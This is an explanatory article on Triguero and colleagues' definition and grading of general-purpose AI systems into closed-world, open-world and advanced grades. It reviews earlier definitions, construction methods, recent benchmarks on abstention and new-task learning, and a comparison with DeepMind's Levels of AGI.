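# Triguero et al.'s definition and taxonomy of general-purpose AI systems (2024)

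## How the paper defines and grades general-purpose AI systems

A general-purpose AI system (GPAIS, singular or plural) can carry out many different tasks. The term covers systems between two older categories, fixed-purpose AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). People build and train fixed-purpose AI, also called narrow AI, for one task, such as reading number plates. AGI is, roughly, AI as capable as a human at most or all intellectual tasks, though researchers define it differently. GPAIS range from a network that sorts several kinds of photograph to ChatGPT, and there is no agreed definition of the category. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites a 2023 review by Moës and Ryan of The Future Society, which found no convergence among 28 academic and policy definitions.

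Computer scientists Isaac Triguero, Daniel Molina, Javier Poyatos, Javier Del Ser and Francisco Herrera offered their own definition in *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)* (2023), which *Information Fusion* published in March 2024. They work at universities in Granada, Nottingham and the Basque Country and at the research centre Tecnalia.

Triguero and colleagues meant the paper as a primer for researchers and practitioners. People who work on AutoML (software that chooses and tunes learning algorithms), few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples) and continual learning (learning a stream of tasks without losing the earlier ones) attack related problems, mostly in separate literatures. The paper was meant to give all of them a shared taxonomy in which to place their work. Most earlier definitions came instead from the debate over the EU's AI Act, where the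 wording of a definition determines who has legal duties.

Triguero and colleagues treat foundation models as one kind of general-purpose AI system (GPAIS) among several, though many writers use the two terms interchangeably, which causes some confusion. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can then adapt it to many later tasks, often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on data for a particular task. Triguero and colleagues cite AutoML-Zero as a GPAIS that is not a foundation model. It uses a set of tasks to search for new learning algorithms, with no broad pre-training or later fine-tuning.

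### Four earlier definitions

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by their intended purpose, which made systems without a particular purpose hard to classify. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, tried to fix this in its text of 6 December 2022, which defined a GPAIS as a system that its provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, translation or question answering. Under this text, such a system "may be used in a plurality of contexts" and may form part of many other AI systems.

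Triguero and colleagues find this definition far too inclusive, citing *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023). Hacker and colleagues argue that the word "may" makes wide use an example of generality when it should be a condition, so every simple image or speech recogniser qualifies. In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) suspect that even linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, might qualify. They also cite a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said the draft definition covered their systems and another 13% could not tell.

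In a policy brief, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Alex Hanna, Timnit Gebru and others called the Council's broad wording a good model because a law written around chatbots would soon become outdated. That is a reasonable argument about who should have legal duties, but it does little to show that the wording explains what makes a system general.

The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) predates the Council's text by seven months and contains almost the same list of functions, but adds the condition that the system must be able to have multiple purposes, intended and unintended. The institute, a non-profit that works on technological risk, illustrated this with image recognition. A system that spots only signs of skin cancer or only potholes has one intended purpose, while a system that spots both has two. Triguero and colleagues consider this wording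 adequate for discussing GPAIS in general. They object to the accompanying commentary, which characterised current GPAIS by their scale and by transfer learning (applying knowledge from one task to another), because that describes foundation models and leaves out other methods.

Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues (2022), in *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems*, dropped the list of functions. On their definition, a GPAIS can do several different tasks, either as it stands or after someone adapts it, and its developers must not have "intentionally and specifically trained" it for all of them. Triguero and colleagues also like this definition, but object that it does not separate GPAIS from AGI. They treat it as roughly equivalent to the Future of Life Institute's definition. The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because three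 of the five people who wrote the 2022 proposal list that institute as an affiliation.

Simeon Campos and Romain Laurent then edited the Gutierrez wording in 2023. Concerned about risk, they removed "be adapted to" and "intentionally" and added "valuable" before "tasks". BERT, an early language model from Google, can be fine-tuned into a translator, but the result will not easily do anything else, so they saw little reason to group it with the most capable models. Triguero and colleagues accept the safety point but reject the narrower definition, because a term that covers only the riskiest models would be of little help to research areas that work on generality by more modest means. This is a fair reply for a survey of research, but it doesn't weaken the case for a narrower legal term, because regulators and survey writers can need the term for different purposes.

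### Known tasks and new ones

In the paper's formal definition, *T* is a task for which some data exist. A fixed-purpose system handles one task at a time, and what it learns from one does not carry over to the next. A GPAIS handles *N* tasks, T₁ to T_N, at time *t*. At a later time, *t* + Δ*t*, *K* more tasks may arrive, T_(N+1) to T_(N+K), possibly with little data.

In a closed world, those *K* tasks never come. The designers know all the tasks during training, normally have enough data for each, and expect to retrain the whole system if they are wrong about the tasks. In an open world, the system meets new tasks and typically has to reuse what it learned at time *t* to learn them quickly.

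For example, suppose a company has a network for three image-classification tasks: telling cars from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. It has 5,000 labelled photographs for each task, so *N* = 3. Later, a farmer wants to tell healthy potato leaves from blighted ones and sends 20 labelled photographs, ten of each kind, so *K* = 1.

As a closed-world system, the network can't help the farmer. It has outputs for only three questions, so it will label a picture of a leaf "cat" or "unripe". The company can add a fourth output and retrain on all 15,020 photographs. That keeps the three old tasks working, but the new task has only 20 pictures, so the network may memorise them and fail on new ones.

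An open-world system would handle the new task without retraining. The inner layers of the network already turn any photograph *x* into a list of numbers, *f*(*x*), that describes its shapes, colours and textures. The company leaves those layers unchanged, so the old tasks are unaffected. It averages *f*(*x*) over the ten healthy leaves and again over the ten blighted ones, then gives each new leaf the label whose average is closer to that leaf's *f*(*x*). Whether this works depends on what the network learned from the old tasks, which would probably help with spots on leaves if it came from blemished tomatoes but probably not if it came from motorbikes.

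"Open world" has another meaning in AI research. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, use it for sudden, unannounced changes that make a system perform worse. The system has to detect the change, characterise it and adapt to it quickly and without help. In chess, for example, the board might have extra columns, or captured pieces might re-enter the game after a delay. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme on such problems, SAIL-ON, from 2019 to 2023. It kept the people who devised the changes separate from the people who designed the systems.

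The farmer's request is different because it arrives as a named task with labelled examples. The equivalent in Holder and colleagues' sense would be electric scooters appearing without notice among the photographs of cars and motorbikes. Triguero and colleagues would call that case closed-world because, in discussing continual learning, they class a method as closed-world when the tasks stay the same and only the data shift. Conversely, an engineer who spends a week fine-tuning a foundation model for a new task has shown that it is open-world in Triguero and colleagues' sense, but Holder and colleagues exclude adaptation by developers.

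### Definition 5 and the grades

Triguero and colleagues number their own definition 5, after the four they review. A GPAIS, on this definition, is an advanced AI system that can do a number of distinct tasks and do them effectively. How able and how autonomous it is then depends on several characteristics, of which they name four:

- adapting to, or performing well on, new tasks that arise later;
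- competence in domains for which nobody intentionally and specifically trained it;
- learning from limited data;
- acknowledging its own limits, proactively, so as to improve.

Triguero et al. use this and the two kinds of world to sort GPAIS into levels. Closed-world GPAIS are the simplest. They do more than one task but are not expected to do tasks they weren't trained for. This definition is broader than the one Gutierrez and colleagues proposed, which requires a system to do some untrained tasks, so the company's three-task network is a GPAIS only under Definition 5.

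The next category, open-world GPAIS, can take on new tasks but may do them badly without any sign of it. Triguero and colleagues are referring to hallucination, the confident false statements that language models produce.

An advanced GPAIS either has the information a new task needs or recognises that it does not. It tracks its confidence in its answers, asks or looks for feedback, and uses that feedback to improve. Triguero et al. connect this with active learning, in which a model chooses which examples a human or another source should label. If a leaf on the potato farm fell almost exactly halfway between the two averages, an ordinary open-world system would still print "blighted", while an advanced one would withhold its answer, request a label for that leaf and correct its averages. In 2023, Triguero et al. knew of no system that had reached this grade.

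The paper uses "advanced" in two senses. Definition 5 calls every GPAIS an advanced AI system, but *advanced GPAIS* is also the name of a grade, and nobody had yet built a system of that grade. From here on, "advanced" refers only to the grade.

Triguero and colleagues place AGI at the top of their taxonomy and reserve initiative, consciousness and complex reasoning for it. Elsewhere they add an understanding of causes and the curiosity to explore new tasks. Reasoning can be tested, but there is no agreed test for consciousness, and a machine might plausibly have one without the other. The paper has no rule for classifying such a machine, so AGI is the least usable level of the taxonomy. Initiative also fails to clearly separate AGI from the level below, since an advanced GPAIS that looks for information it lacks already shows some initiative.

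### Objections to the wording

Definition 5 doesn't specify how many tasks make a range or how well a system must do them to perform "effectively". Moës, in a proposal that Uuk and colleagues reproduce, suggested a threshold for the EU of ten or more tasks from an official list. Someone would have to write that list, and tasks are hard to count. Uuk and colleagues point to O*NET, a catalogue of occupational tasks with 19,500 task statements. It lists "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them separately, although they could easily be one task, so whether a system counts as general-purpose could depend on how the list divides tasks.

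Others have since tried to measure generality, which Triguero and colleagues did not attempt. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) worked from the EU's legal definition. Their paper, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes scoring a model in several cognitive domains, including quantitative and logical reasoning, and combining the scores into a single measure of generality.

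Even with thresholds, two systems could be hard to rank, because each could be better on a different one of the four characteristics. Take two invented systems, A and B, that handle the same tasks and do equally well outside their training. A learns a new image task from 20 photographs but never signals when it is wrong. B needs 5,000 photographs for the same task, but it flags nine in ten of its own errors and requests the labels it lacks. A is therefore better at learning from little data, and B at acknowledging its limits. One system clearly outranks another only if it is at least as good on all four characteristics and better on at least one, and neither A nor B meets that test. Ranking them requires deciding how much each characteristic weighs, which the definition doesn't specify. The ladder does seem to favour B, because self-diagnosis separates the advanced level from the open-world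 level, but Triguero et al. do not argue for putting self-diagnosis ahead of fast learning.

There is some evidence that coping with something new and recognising it as new are separate abilities, at least in the games and perception tasks of the SAIL-ON programme. Holder and colleagues conclude from the programme that performance after a surprise does not directly depend on detecting it accurately. Some agents were resilient because their approach did not depend on the details that had changed.

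Triguero and colleagues write that the key difference between closed-world and open-world systems lies in "the expectation of new tasks", and that expectation belongs to the people who deploy a system. The company's network might be closed-world while people want only three tasks from it, then open-world when an engineer reuses its inner layers for potato leaves, even though no number inside it has changed. The labels do partly reflect the system's design, since some designs are much easier to reuse than others. But the label "closed-world" alone doesn't show whether a system cannot take on new tasks or nobody has asked it to.

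"Autonomy" is the least clear word in the definition. For most of the paper it means learning without human design work, and Triguero and colleagues describe research that tries to make AI more self-sufficient and remove people from model building. Yet they also hold that acknowledging limits and asking for help, often from a human, would make GPAIS *more* autonomous. These uses can be reconciled if autonomy concerns who decides when help is necessary. A junior doctor who knows when to call a consultant needs less supervision than one who doesn't, even if the first makes more calls. This is a sensible idea, but Triguero and colleagues do not state it, and it does not fit AutoML, which aims to remove the need for an expert altogether.

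Triguero and colleagues have a good answer to much of this. A system is a GPAIS if it performs a range of distinct tasks, and the four characteristics determine only the degree to which it is one. A system that is weak on all four can still qualify, so being unable to rank A and B excludes neither. They acknowledge that their categories of methods overlap, but they wanted to orient researchers rather than measure anything, and a loose vocabulary can be better for that than a strict one.

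The answer works less well at the lower edge, where the question is only whether a system does several distinct tasks effectively, because nobody has precisely defined "distinct" or "effectively".

### Five systems to try it on

Some of these verdicts are in the paper, and others are inferences from it.

- AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Triguero and colleagues do not discuss it. By inference it is fixed-purpose AI: each new protein is a new input to the same task, however many proteins it gets through.
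- A speech-transcription model turns recorded speech into text in the same language. This too is fixed-purpose by inference, and a fairly safe one, because the authors fault the Council's draft for letting simple speech recognisers in. A version that also translated would have two tasks and might slip in as a closed-world GPAIS.
- Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, is a single network that plays Atari games, captions images, chats and controls a robot arm. Triguero and colleagues call it a general-purpose agent and count it among the most successful examples of multi-task learning, meaning training on several tasks at once. They say that traditional multi-task systems are typically closed-world, so closed-world is the likeliest grade for Gato. That part is an inference, and they add that fine-tuning can carry such a model into the open world.
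- The ChatGPT of 2023, OpenAI's chatbot, is an open-world GPAIS and falls short of advanced. Here the authors are explicit: they class ChatGPT as a foundation model, call foundation models inherently open-world, and deny them the higher grade.
- A frontier model of late 2026 is one of the most capable large models available at that date. A paper from 2023 holds no verdict on it, and its grade turns on how reliably it recognises what it cannot do and then goes for help.

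## How such systems are built, and whether any has reached the highest grade

Definition 5 describes what a GPAIS can do but not how to build one. Triguero and colleagues sort the methods into two branches. In AI-powered AI, one AI method designs or improves another. In the single-model branch, one model becomes general by learning from many tasks or a very large amount of data.

AI-powered AI divides further into design and enrichment. Design methods make choices that an engineer would otherwise make, from the settings of a known algorithm up to the whole algorithm. Enrichment methods help an existing algorithm learn, for instance by giving it extra data.

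| Branch | Method | What it does | Closed or open world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Hyper-parameter optimisation | Tunes settings, such as how fast a network learns | No explicit label; open if the settings help with new tasks |
| Design | Algorithm selection | Picks a suitable algorithm, often with its settings | Either |
| Design | Algorithm construction | Builds a new algorithm from basic parts | Closed so far |
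| Enrichment | Discovering new behaviours | Adapts a model as data or tasks change | Either |
| Enrichment | Data generation | Creates artificial examples or practice environments | No explicit label; potentially open |
| Enrichment | Learning to learn | Uses many tasks to make the next one quicker to learn | Mostly open |
| Enrichment | Active learning | Chooses which examples a person should label | Open, and potentially advanced |
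| Enrichment | Cooperative learning | Combines several models or agents | Either, depending on the models |
| Single model | Multi-task learning | Trains one model on several tasks at once | Typically closed |
| Single model | Foundation models | Trains one model broadly, then adapts it | Open |

These categories overlap, as Triguero and colleagues acknowledge. Meta-learning, which they also call learning to learn, can suggest settings for a new dataset (design) or help a model learn from a few examples (enrichment). When ChatGPT grades another language model's answers, a foundation model is being used for AI-powered AI. Triguero and colleagues welcome such mixtures and expect progress to come from them, so the table is more useful as a list of approaches to combine than as a set of separate categories.

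### Searching for a learning algorithm

The paper's main examples of algorithm construction include *AutoML-Zero*, in which Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to find complete learning algorithms using only simple mathematics. They represented each algorithm as a short program with three parts. *Setup* prepares a small memory, *Predict* turns an input into an answer, and *Learn* adjusts the memory after the program receives the right answer. The programs could use 65 operations of roughly high-school level. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts.

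The search then works like this:

1. Start with a population of 100 to 1,000 empty programs.
2. Score each program on one or more small tasks. It trains by running *Predict* and then *Learn* on each example, then runs only *Predict* on fresh examples. Its score is the median accuracy across the tasks.
3. Pick ten programs at random and copy the best one.
4. Usually, change the copy at random by adding or deleting an instruction, scrambling one of the three parts, or altering one detail of an instruction.
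5. Add the copy to the population, drop the oldest program, and repeat.

Good programs are so rare in this space that random search found only about one acceptable program in ten million, even on simple linear data. The search therefore had to be fast, and each processor core searched 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second.

One experiment shows why variety of tasks matters. Real and colleagues labelled data with a "teacher", a neural network with random weights (the numbers that determine what a network computes). When the search used one task, it produced a program with the teacher's weights written into it. Memorising one set of weights no longer worked when the search used many tasks, such as 100, each with different weights. It then arrived at backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, which uses errors at the output to determine how to adjust the earlier layers.

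The gains on real photographs were modest. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled images. The best evolved algorithm classified 84.06% of unseen images correctly, against 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.65% for logistic regression, a simpler method. Moving evolved algorithms to new tasks also took retuning, and sometimes people had to work out what individual lines of code did, which supports the closed-world label.

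It is less clear that AutoML-Zero is a GPAIS at all. All five researchers behind the original paper, with four others, later wrote *Evolutionary Computation for the Design and Enrichment of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods that imitate natural selection. The survey lists AutoML-Zero under closed-world GPAIS, but Poyatos and colleagues concede that the closed-world achievements so far consider only a single task, while Definition 5 requires several. One could reply that the search is the general-purpose system and each evolved program is just its output, but then a new task may mean searching again for days.

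Triguero and colleagues thought that algorithm construction could become open-world, for example by evolving the programs further on new tasks. A year later, Poyatos and colleagues still found no evolutionary method that selected or built algorithms for an open world. The closest method on their open-world list is XferNAS, which combines knowledge from several earlier tasks to design a neural network for a new one.

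### Learning from few examples, and asking for more

The company with the potato-leaf problem reused layers that it had trained for other purposes and hoped that their output, *f*(*x*), would capture blight. Meta-learning trains the layers for this kind of reuse. A common version, the prototypical network, does it as follows:

1. From a large collection of labelled photographs, draw two categories at random, say roses and tulips, with ten pictures of each.
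2. Average *f*(*x*) over the roses and again over the tulips.
3. Take another picture of a rose and measure its squared distance to the rose average, *d*₁, and to the tulip average, *d*₂. The network's probability that it is a rose is *p* = e^(−*d*₁) / (e^(−*d*₁) + e^(−*d*₂)).
4. Adjust the layers to raise *p*, then repeat with thousands of other pairs of categories.

For example, if *d*₁ = 1 and *d*₂ = 3, *p* is 0.88, and training pushes it higher by moving the picture closer to the other roses and further from the tulips. The network is never trained on potato leaves, but it has been trained to form categories from ten pictures each, so the farmer's 20 photographs may be enough to set two new averages with no further training. Triguero and colleagues describe such methods as two models, one that gathers "meta-knowledge" from many tasks and a base model that applies it to a new one. Here,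 the layers hold the meta-knowledge and the two averages are the base model. The method tends to fail when the new task is too different from the training tasks.

Active learning selects the examples most worth labeling. Suppose the farmer has 500 more photographs without labels and time to label five. The program calculates *p* for each photograph and selects the five closest to 0.5. Labeling a leaf at 0.97 would probably change the program little, while labeling one at 0.52 could move the boundary between healthy and blighted. The farmer labels the five leaves, the program recalculates its averages, and the process repeats.

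This simple form of active learning has a serious limitation, because it can measure uncertainty between two labels but cannot detect when neither applies. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a tractor, which lies far from both averages, at squared distances of 100 and 110. The formula gives the nearer label a probability above 99.99%, so the program labels the tractor a blighted leaf without asking for help. Triguero and colleagues recognise the general difficulty when they write that a system needs "sufficient reasoning tools to identify the need for guidance".

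### The judgement of 2023

In 2023, Triguero and colleagues judged that no system was yet advanced, not even foundation models with meta-learning added. They thought developers would have to combine such models with other methods, such as active learning, to reach that grade.

Triguero et al. based this judgement on hallucination and missing components, and ran no tests. That makes it hard to apply to later systems. A language model might learn during ordinary training to ask a question, look something up and revise its answer, without a separate active-learning component. It would then do what the advanced grade describes, so judging it by its behaviour would be fairer than judging it by its components.

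The paper's account of adaptation was also narrow for its time. It treats adaptation mainly as fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights and needs a reasonable amount of data. Language models can also adapt from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. If a user pastes in a few customer complaints, each labelled with the right department, the model will often sort the next complaint correctly. Foundation models are therefore better at learning from limited data than the paper suggests.

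The follow-up survey seems to reverse the judgement. Poyatos and colleagues write that generative AI systems are characterised by, among other things, "proactive acknowledgment of their own limitations". They offer no experiment to support this, and the sentence repeats the characteristics in Definition 5 almost word for word, so it is probably a loose restatement and not a new finding. Elsewhere in the survey, they write that GPAIS *should* ask for missing data. Molina, Poyatos and colleagues published a journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation* in January 2025.

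The definition has had some uptake. Triguero et al.'s original paper had 72 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications, by June 2026. A special session at the 2025 IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation, in Hangzhou, adopted Definition 5 nearly word for word. Two of the session's four organisers, Triguero and Molina, had co-written the paper, and a third had co-written the follow-up, so the session is weak evidence that the definition has spread beyond its authors' circle.

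### Knowing when to ask

Some recent models seldom make up answers to factual questions. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience v1.1, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The 45% floor matters because a model that declined every question would never hallucinate.

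A model may be unable to answer a question properly because it lacks the facts, or because the question is ambiguous, rests on a false premise or omits essential information. Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench (2025) covers many such cases. *EARS* (2026) summarises the results as showing that even strong reasoning models frequently answered when they should have declined. Those models are older than Gemini 4 Carbon, so the findings don't conflict with its good score on facts, but that score doesn't show that it can recognise the other kinds of questions it should decline.

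Developers can train for the wider skill. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model rewarded in training both for declining and for explaining what was missing. One test problem was about drying times but included no quantities. The baseline models made up times, while Abstain-R1 named the missing variables. On a medical question, the baselines assumed unstated details and chose a diagnosis, while Abstain-R1 again pointed out the gap. Naming what is missing is closer to the advanced grade than a bare refusal, since it tells the user what to supply.

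In those examples, though, the question was missing something. It is harder for a model to notice a gap in its own skill, and Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, show that such gaps can appear in unexpected places. At Google, they gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but on average they were consistently right across a family only 85.8% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. These scores measure correctness, so they bear on self-knowledge only indirectly, but a model that can count mugs in one picture and not in the next has no simple rule for when to ask for help.

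### Learning unfamiliar tasks

The evidence on new tasks is much stronger. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of small interactive games without instructions. A player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tried the games on human volunteers and found that people can solve every one.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own interface. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without, while Anthropic's Claude Fable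 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, treats the difference as a reason for caution and adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. That caution is fair when comparing models, but Triguero and colleagues classify *systems*, and memory is part of a system, so the higher score is the relevant one for their scheme. The adapter also doesn't supply the solution. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

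A model can give the right answer while only partly understanding the task. *PotARCin* (2026) used ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule. It asked each model for the right output grid and also tested its understanding of the rule in five other ways, including classification, editing and inversion. Over 800 evaluations, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the right grid 89.1% of the time but passed all five other tests only 58.2% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 87.6% and 37.6%. Both ran at low reasoning effort and newer models have since overtaken them, so the size of the gap may well have changed.

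### Learning after deployment

An advanced GPAIS also has to improve from feedback. One way is to keep updating the model's weights, but *Learning through Discernment* (2026) notes that language models forget earlier skills during continual fine-tuning. LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole network, reduces this forgetting, but the model also learns less.

A system can also improve without changes to its model's weights, by storing lessons outside the model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that agents with frozen weights could learn from feedback that arose in their ordinary work. The stored lessons remained useful when another model used them, so an organisation could share what one agent learned with its other agents.

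This kind of learning is hard to measure, because a stronger model may do better on a long series of tasks without having learned anything from the earlier ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) addresses this with six domains, each with a hidden structure that a model can't have learned in its original training, so scores should rise only if the system uses its experience. Showing that a system has reached the advanced grade would require tests like these, ideally with the system itself deciding when to ask for feedback.

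### The grade of a frontier model in late 2026

A frontier model of late 2026 meets the advanced grade's requirement of competence on new tasks, at least when its harness preserves its memory. It partly meets the requirement to recognise its limits, since the best models decline many factual questions they can't answer, but failures on easy tasks remain hard to predict. It also partly meets the requirement to ask for what is missing, since models can learn to do this but often guess without that training. It partly meets the requirement to improve itself by storing lessons, but it still can't make lasting improvements to its weights without forgetting what it learned before.

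That makes the model an open-world GPAIS, just short of advanced. Even this grade may be too high, because the evidence combines the best results of several models. But Triguero and colleagues set no threshold for reliability, so someone who required only occasional self-diagnosis could reasonably call the model advanced.

Anthropic's model Claude is capable of complex reasoning, which Triguero and colleagues reserved for AGI, even though frontier models still fall short of the grade below AGI. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is complex reasoning by any ordinary standard, but it is poor evidence of initiative, because Alpöge guided the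 approach, and it has no bearing on consciousness.

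## Comparison with Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Triguero and colleagues posted the final preprint of their paper on 3 November 2023. Eight researchers at Google DeepMind posted their own scheme a day later, so neither group was responding to the other. In *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) wanted a common vocabulary for comparing models, assessing their risks and tracking progress towards AGI. Their precedent was the standard scale of driving automation, which had made it easier to discuss policy and progress on self-driving cars.

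### Six principles and a grid

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier accounts of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them:

- What a system can do matters, and the process behind it does not.
- Generality (the range of tasks) and performance (how well the system does them) both matter.
- The tasks that count are cognitive and metacognitive. A metacognitive task concerns one's own knowledge, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks add to generality, but AGI does not require them.
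- A system qualifies by showing that it can do the tasks, even if nobody deploys it.
- Tests should use tasks that people value in real life.
- A definition should mark stages on the way to AGI as well as the end point.

"Levels of AGI" classifies systems in a grid, with rows for performance and columns for narrow and general systems. Narrow systems have a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

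| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Mechanical Turk, a website where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | DALL-E 2, an image generator | None |
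| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

From Level 2 upwards, the levels compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose 200 such people and a model write the same essay. If judges rank the model above 120 of them, it is at the 60th percentile, so it is Competent. It would need to rank above 180 to be Expert.

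A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they placed it at Level 1, "Emerging AGI", overall. The label can mislead, because they think Level 2 best matches many earlier definitions of AGI.

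A revision in September 2025 renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". It kept the placements from 2023, so its empty cells do not reflect any assessment of newer models.

### Autonomy on a separate scale

A second scale, also numbered 0 to 5, describes how people use a system. At Level 0 they do everything themselves. At Level 1 the AI is a tool for routine sub-tasks, such as checking grammar, and at Level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work on request, such as summarising documents. At Level 3 it collaborates with people as an equal. At Level 4 the AI leads while people guide it or do parts of the work, and at Level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent.

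Greater capability makes higher autonomy practical. Morris and colleagues expected Emerging AGI to be good enough to act as a consultant, while acting as an agent would probably require Exceptional AGI or better. People can still choose less autonomy than a system's capability allows. For example, a learner driver might practise in an ordinary car even if a perfect self-driving one were available.

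This separation resolves part of the problem with "autonomy" in Definition 5, where Triguero and colleagues grade "autonomy and ability" together. Suppose a hospital has a model that can diagnose patients unaided but only lets it advise doctors. On DeepMind's scales, the model's performance level stays the same and its autonomy level falls to 2. Definition 5 does not capture the hospital's decision, because all four of its characteristics describe the system itself.

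Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous agent knows when to consult a human, and Triguero and colleagues similarly associate asking for help with greater autonomy.

### What the two schemes measure

DeepMind uses percentiles to define "performing well", which Definition 5 does not define. Suppose the company's network sorts 85% of potato leaves correctly. Triguero and colleagues give no rule for deciding whether that is effective. Morris and colleagues would compare the network with trained agronomists sorting the same leaves, and would rate it Competent at that task if at least half of them scored 85% or lower.

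The GPAIS scheme divides generality more finely. DeepMind's narrow column includes systems with a *set* of tasks, so the company's three-task network is narrow AI there but a closed-world GPAIS under Definition 5. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers define and test AI agents, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues in 2025 for treating generality as all or nothing, and instead proposed five levels based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. The GPAIS scheme's closed-world, open-world and advanced grades also fill some of this gap, although they track how a system copes with new tasks more than how many it can do.

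The schemes conflict on consciousness. Triguero and colleagues reserve it for AGI, while Morris and colleagues leave it out because scientists have not agreed on a way to test for it. A machine that outperformed every human at every cognitive task but showed no sign of consciousness would be artificial superintelligence in DeepMind's grid (the general cell of Level 5), but would not clearly qualify as AGI under the GPAIS scheme. DeepMind's choice is more practical for comparing systems.

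Both groups value an AI system's ability to learn new skills and to recognize when it needs help. Morris and colleagues call these abilities "key prerequisites" for generality, while Triguero and colleagues use them to judge how advanced a GPAIS is. So a system that has many skills but can't recognize when it needs help could, in principle, be an open-world GPAIS without being general in DeepMind's sense.

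The difference is smaller in practice. Morris and colleagues classify the ChatGPT of 2023 as general despite its confident errors, and they leave open whether a general system must always pass metacognitive tests. They also add theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want, which Definition 5 does not mention.

Of the two frameworks, only Triguero et al.'s classifies methods. DeepMind's first principle rules this out, so its grid can rate a program that AutoML-Zero discovers but doesn't cover how the search found it. The grid therefore wouldn't help someone choose between meta-learning and active learning.

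### The five systems

| System | GPAIS scheme | Levels of AGI | Source of the DeepMind level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Fixed-purpose AI | Level 5, narrow | Morris and colleagues' paper |
| Speech-transcription model | Fixed-purpose AI | Level 2 or higher, narrow | Inference |
| Gato | Closed-world GPAIS | Probably Level 1, narrow | Inference |
| ChatGPT of 2023 | Open-world GPAIS | Level 1, general | Morris and colleagues' paper |
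| Frontier model of late 2026 | Open-world GPAIS, just short of advanced | Probably Level 2, general | Inference |

The two schemes differ most clearly on AlphaFold. Morris and colleagues give it their highest performance level because it predicts protein shapes better than the world's top scientists. Triguero and colleagues' criteria exclude it from the GPAIS category and so rank it below a mediocre network that sorts three kinds of photograph. ChatGPT is four performance levels below AlphaFold on DeepMind's grid but well above it in the GPAIS scheme. These rankings are compatible because DeepMind's grid rates performance and generality separately, so a Level 5 narrow system is not necessarily closer to AGI than a Level 1 general one.

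The transcription model is narrow because it has one task. Morris and colleagues rate voice assistants such as Siri as Competent, so a good transcription model should reach at least that level. Comparing it with professional transcribers would show whether it ranks higher.

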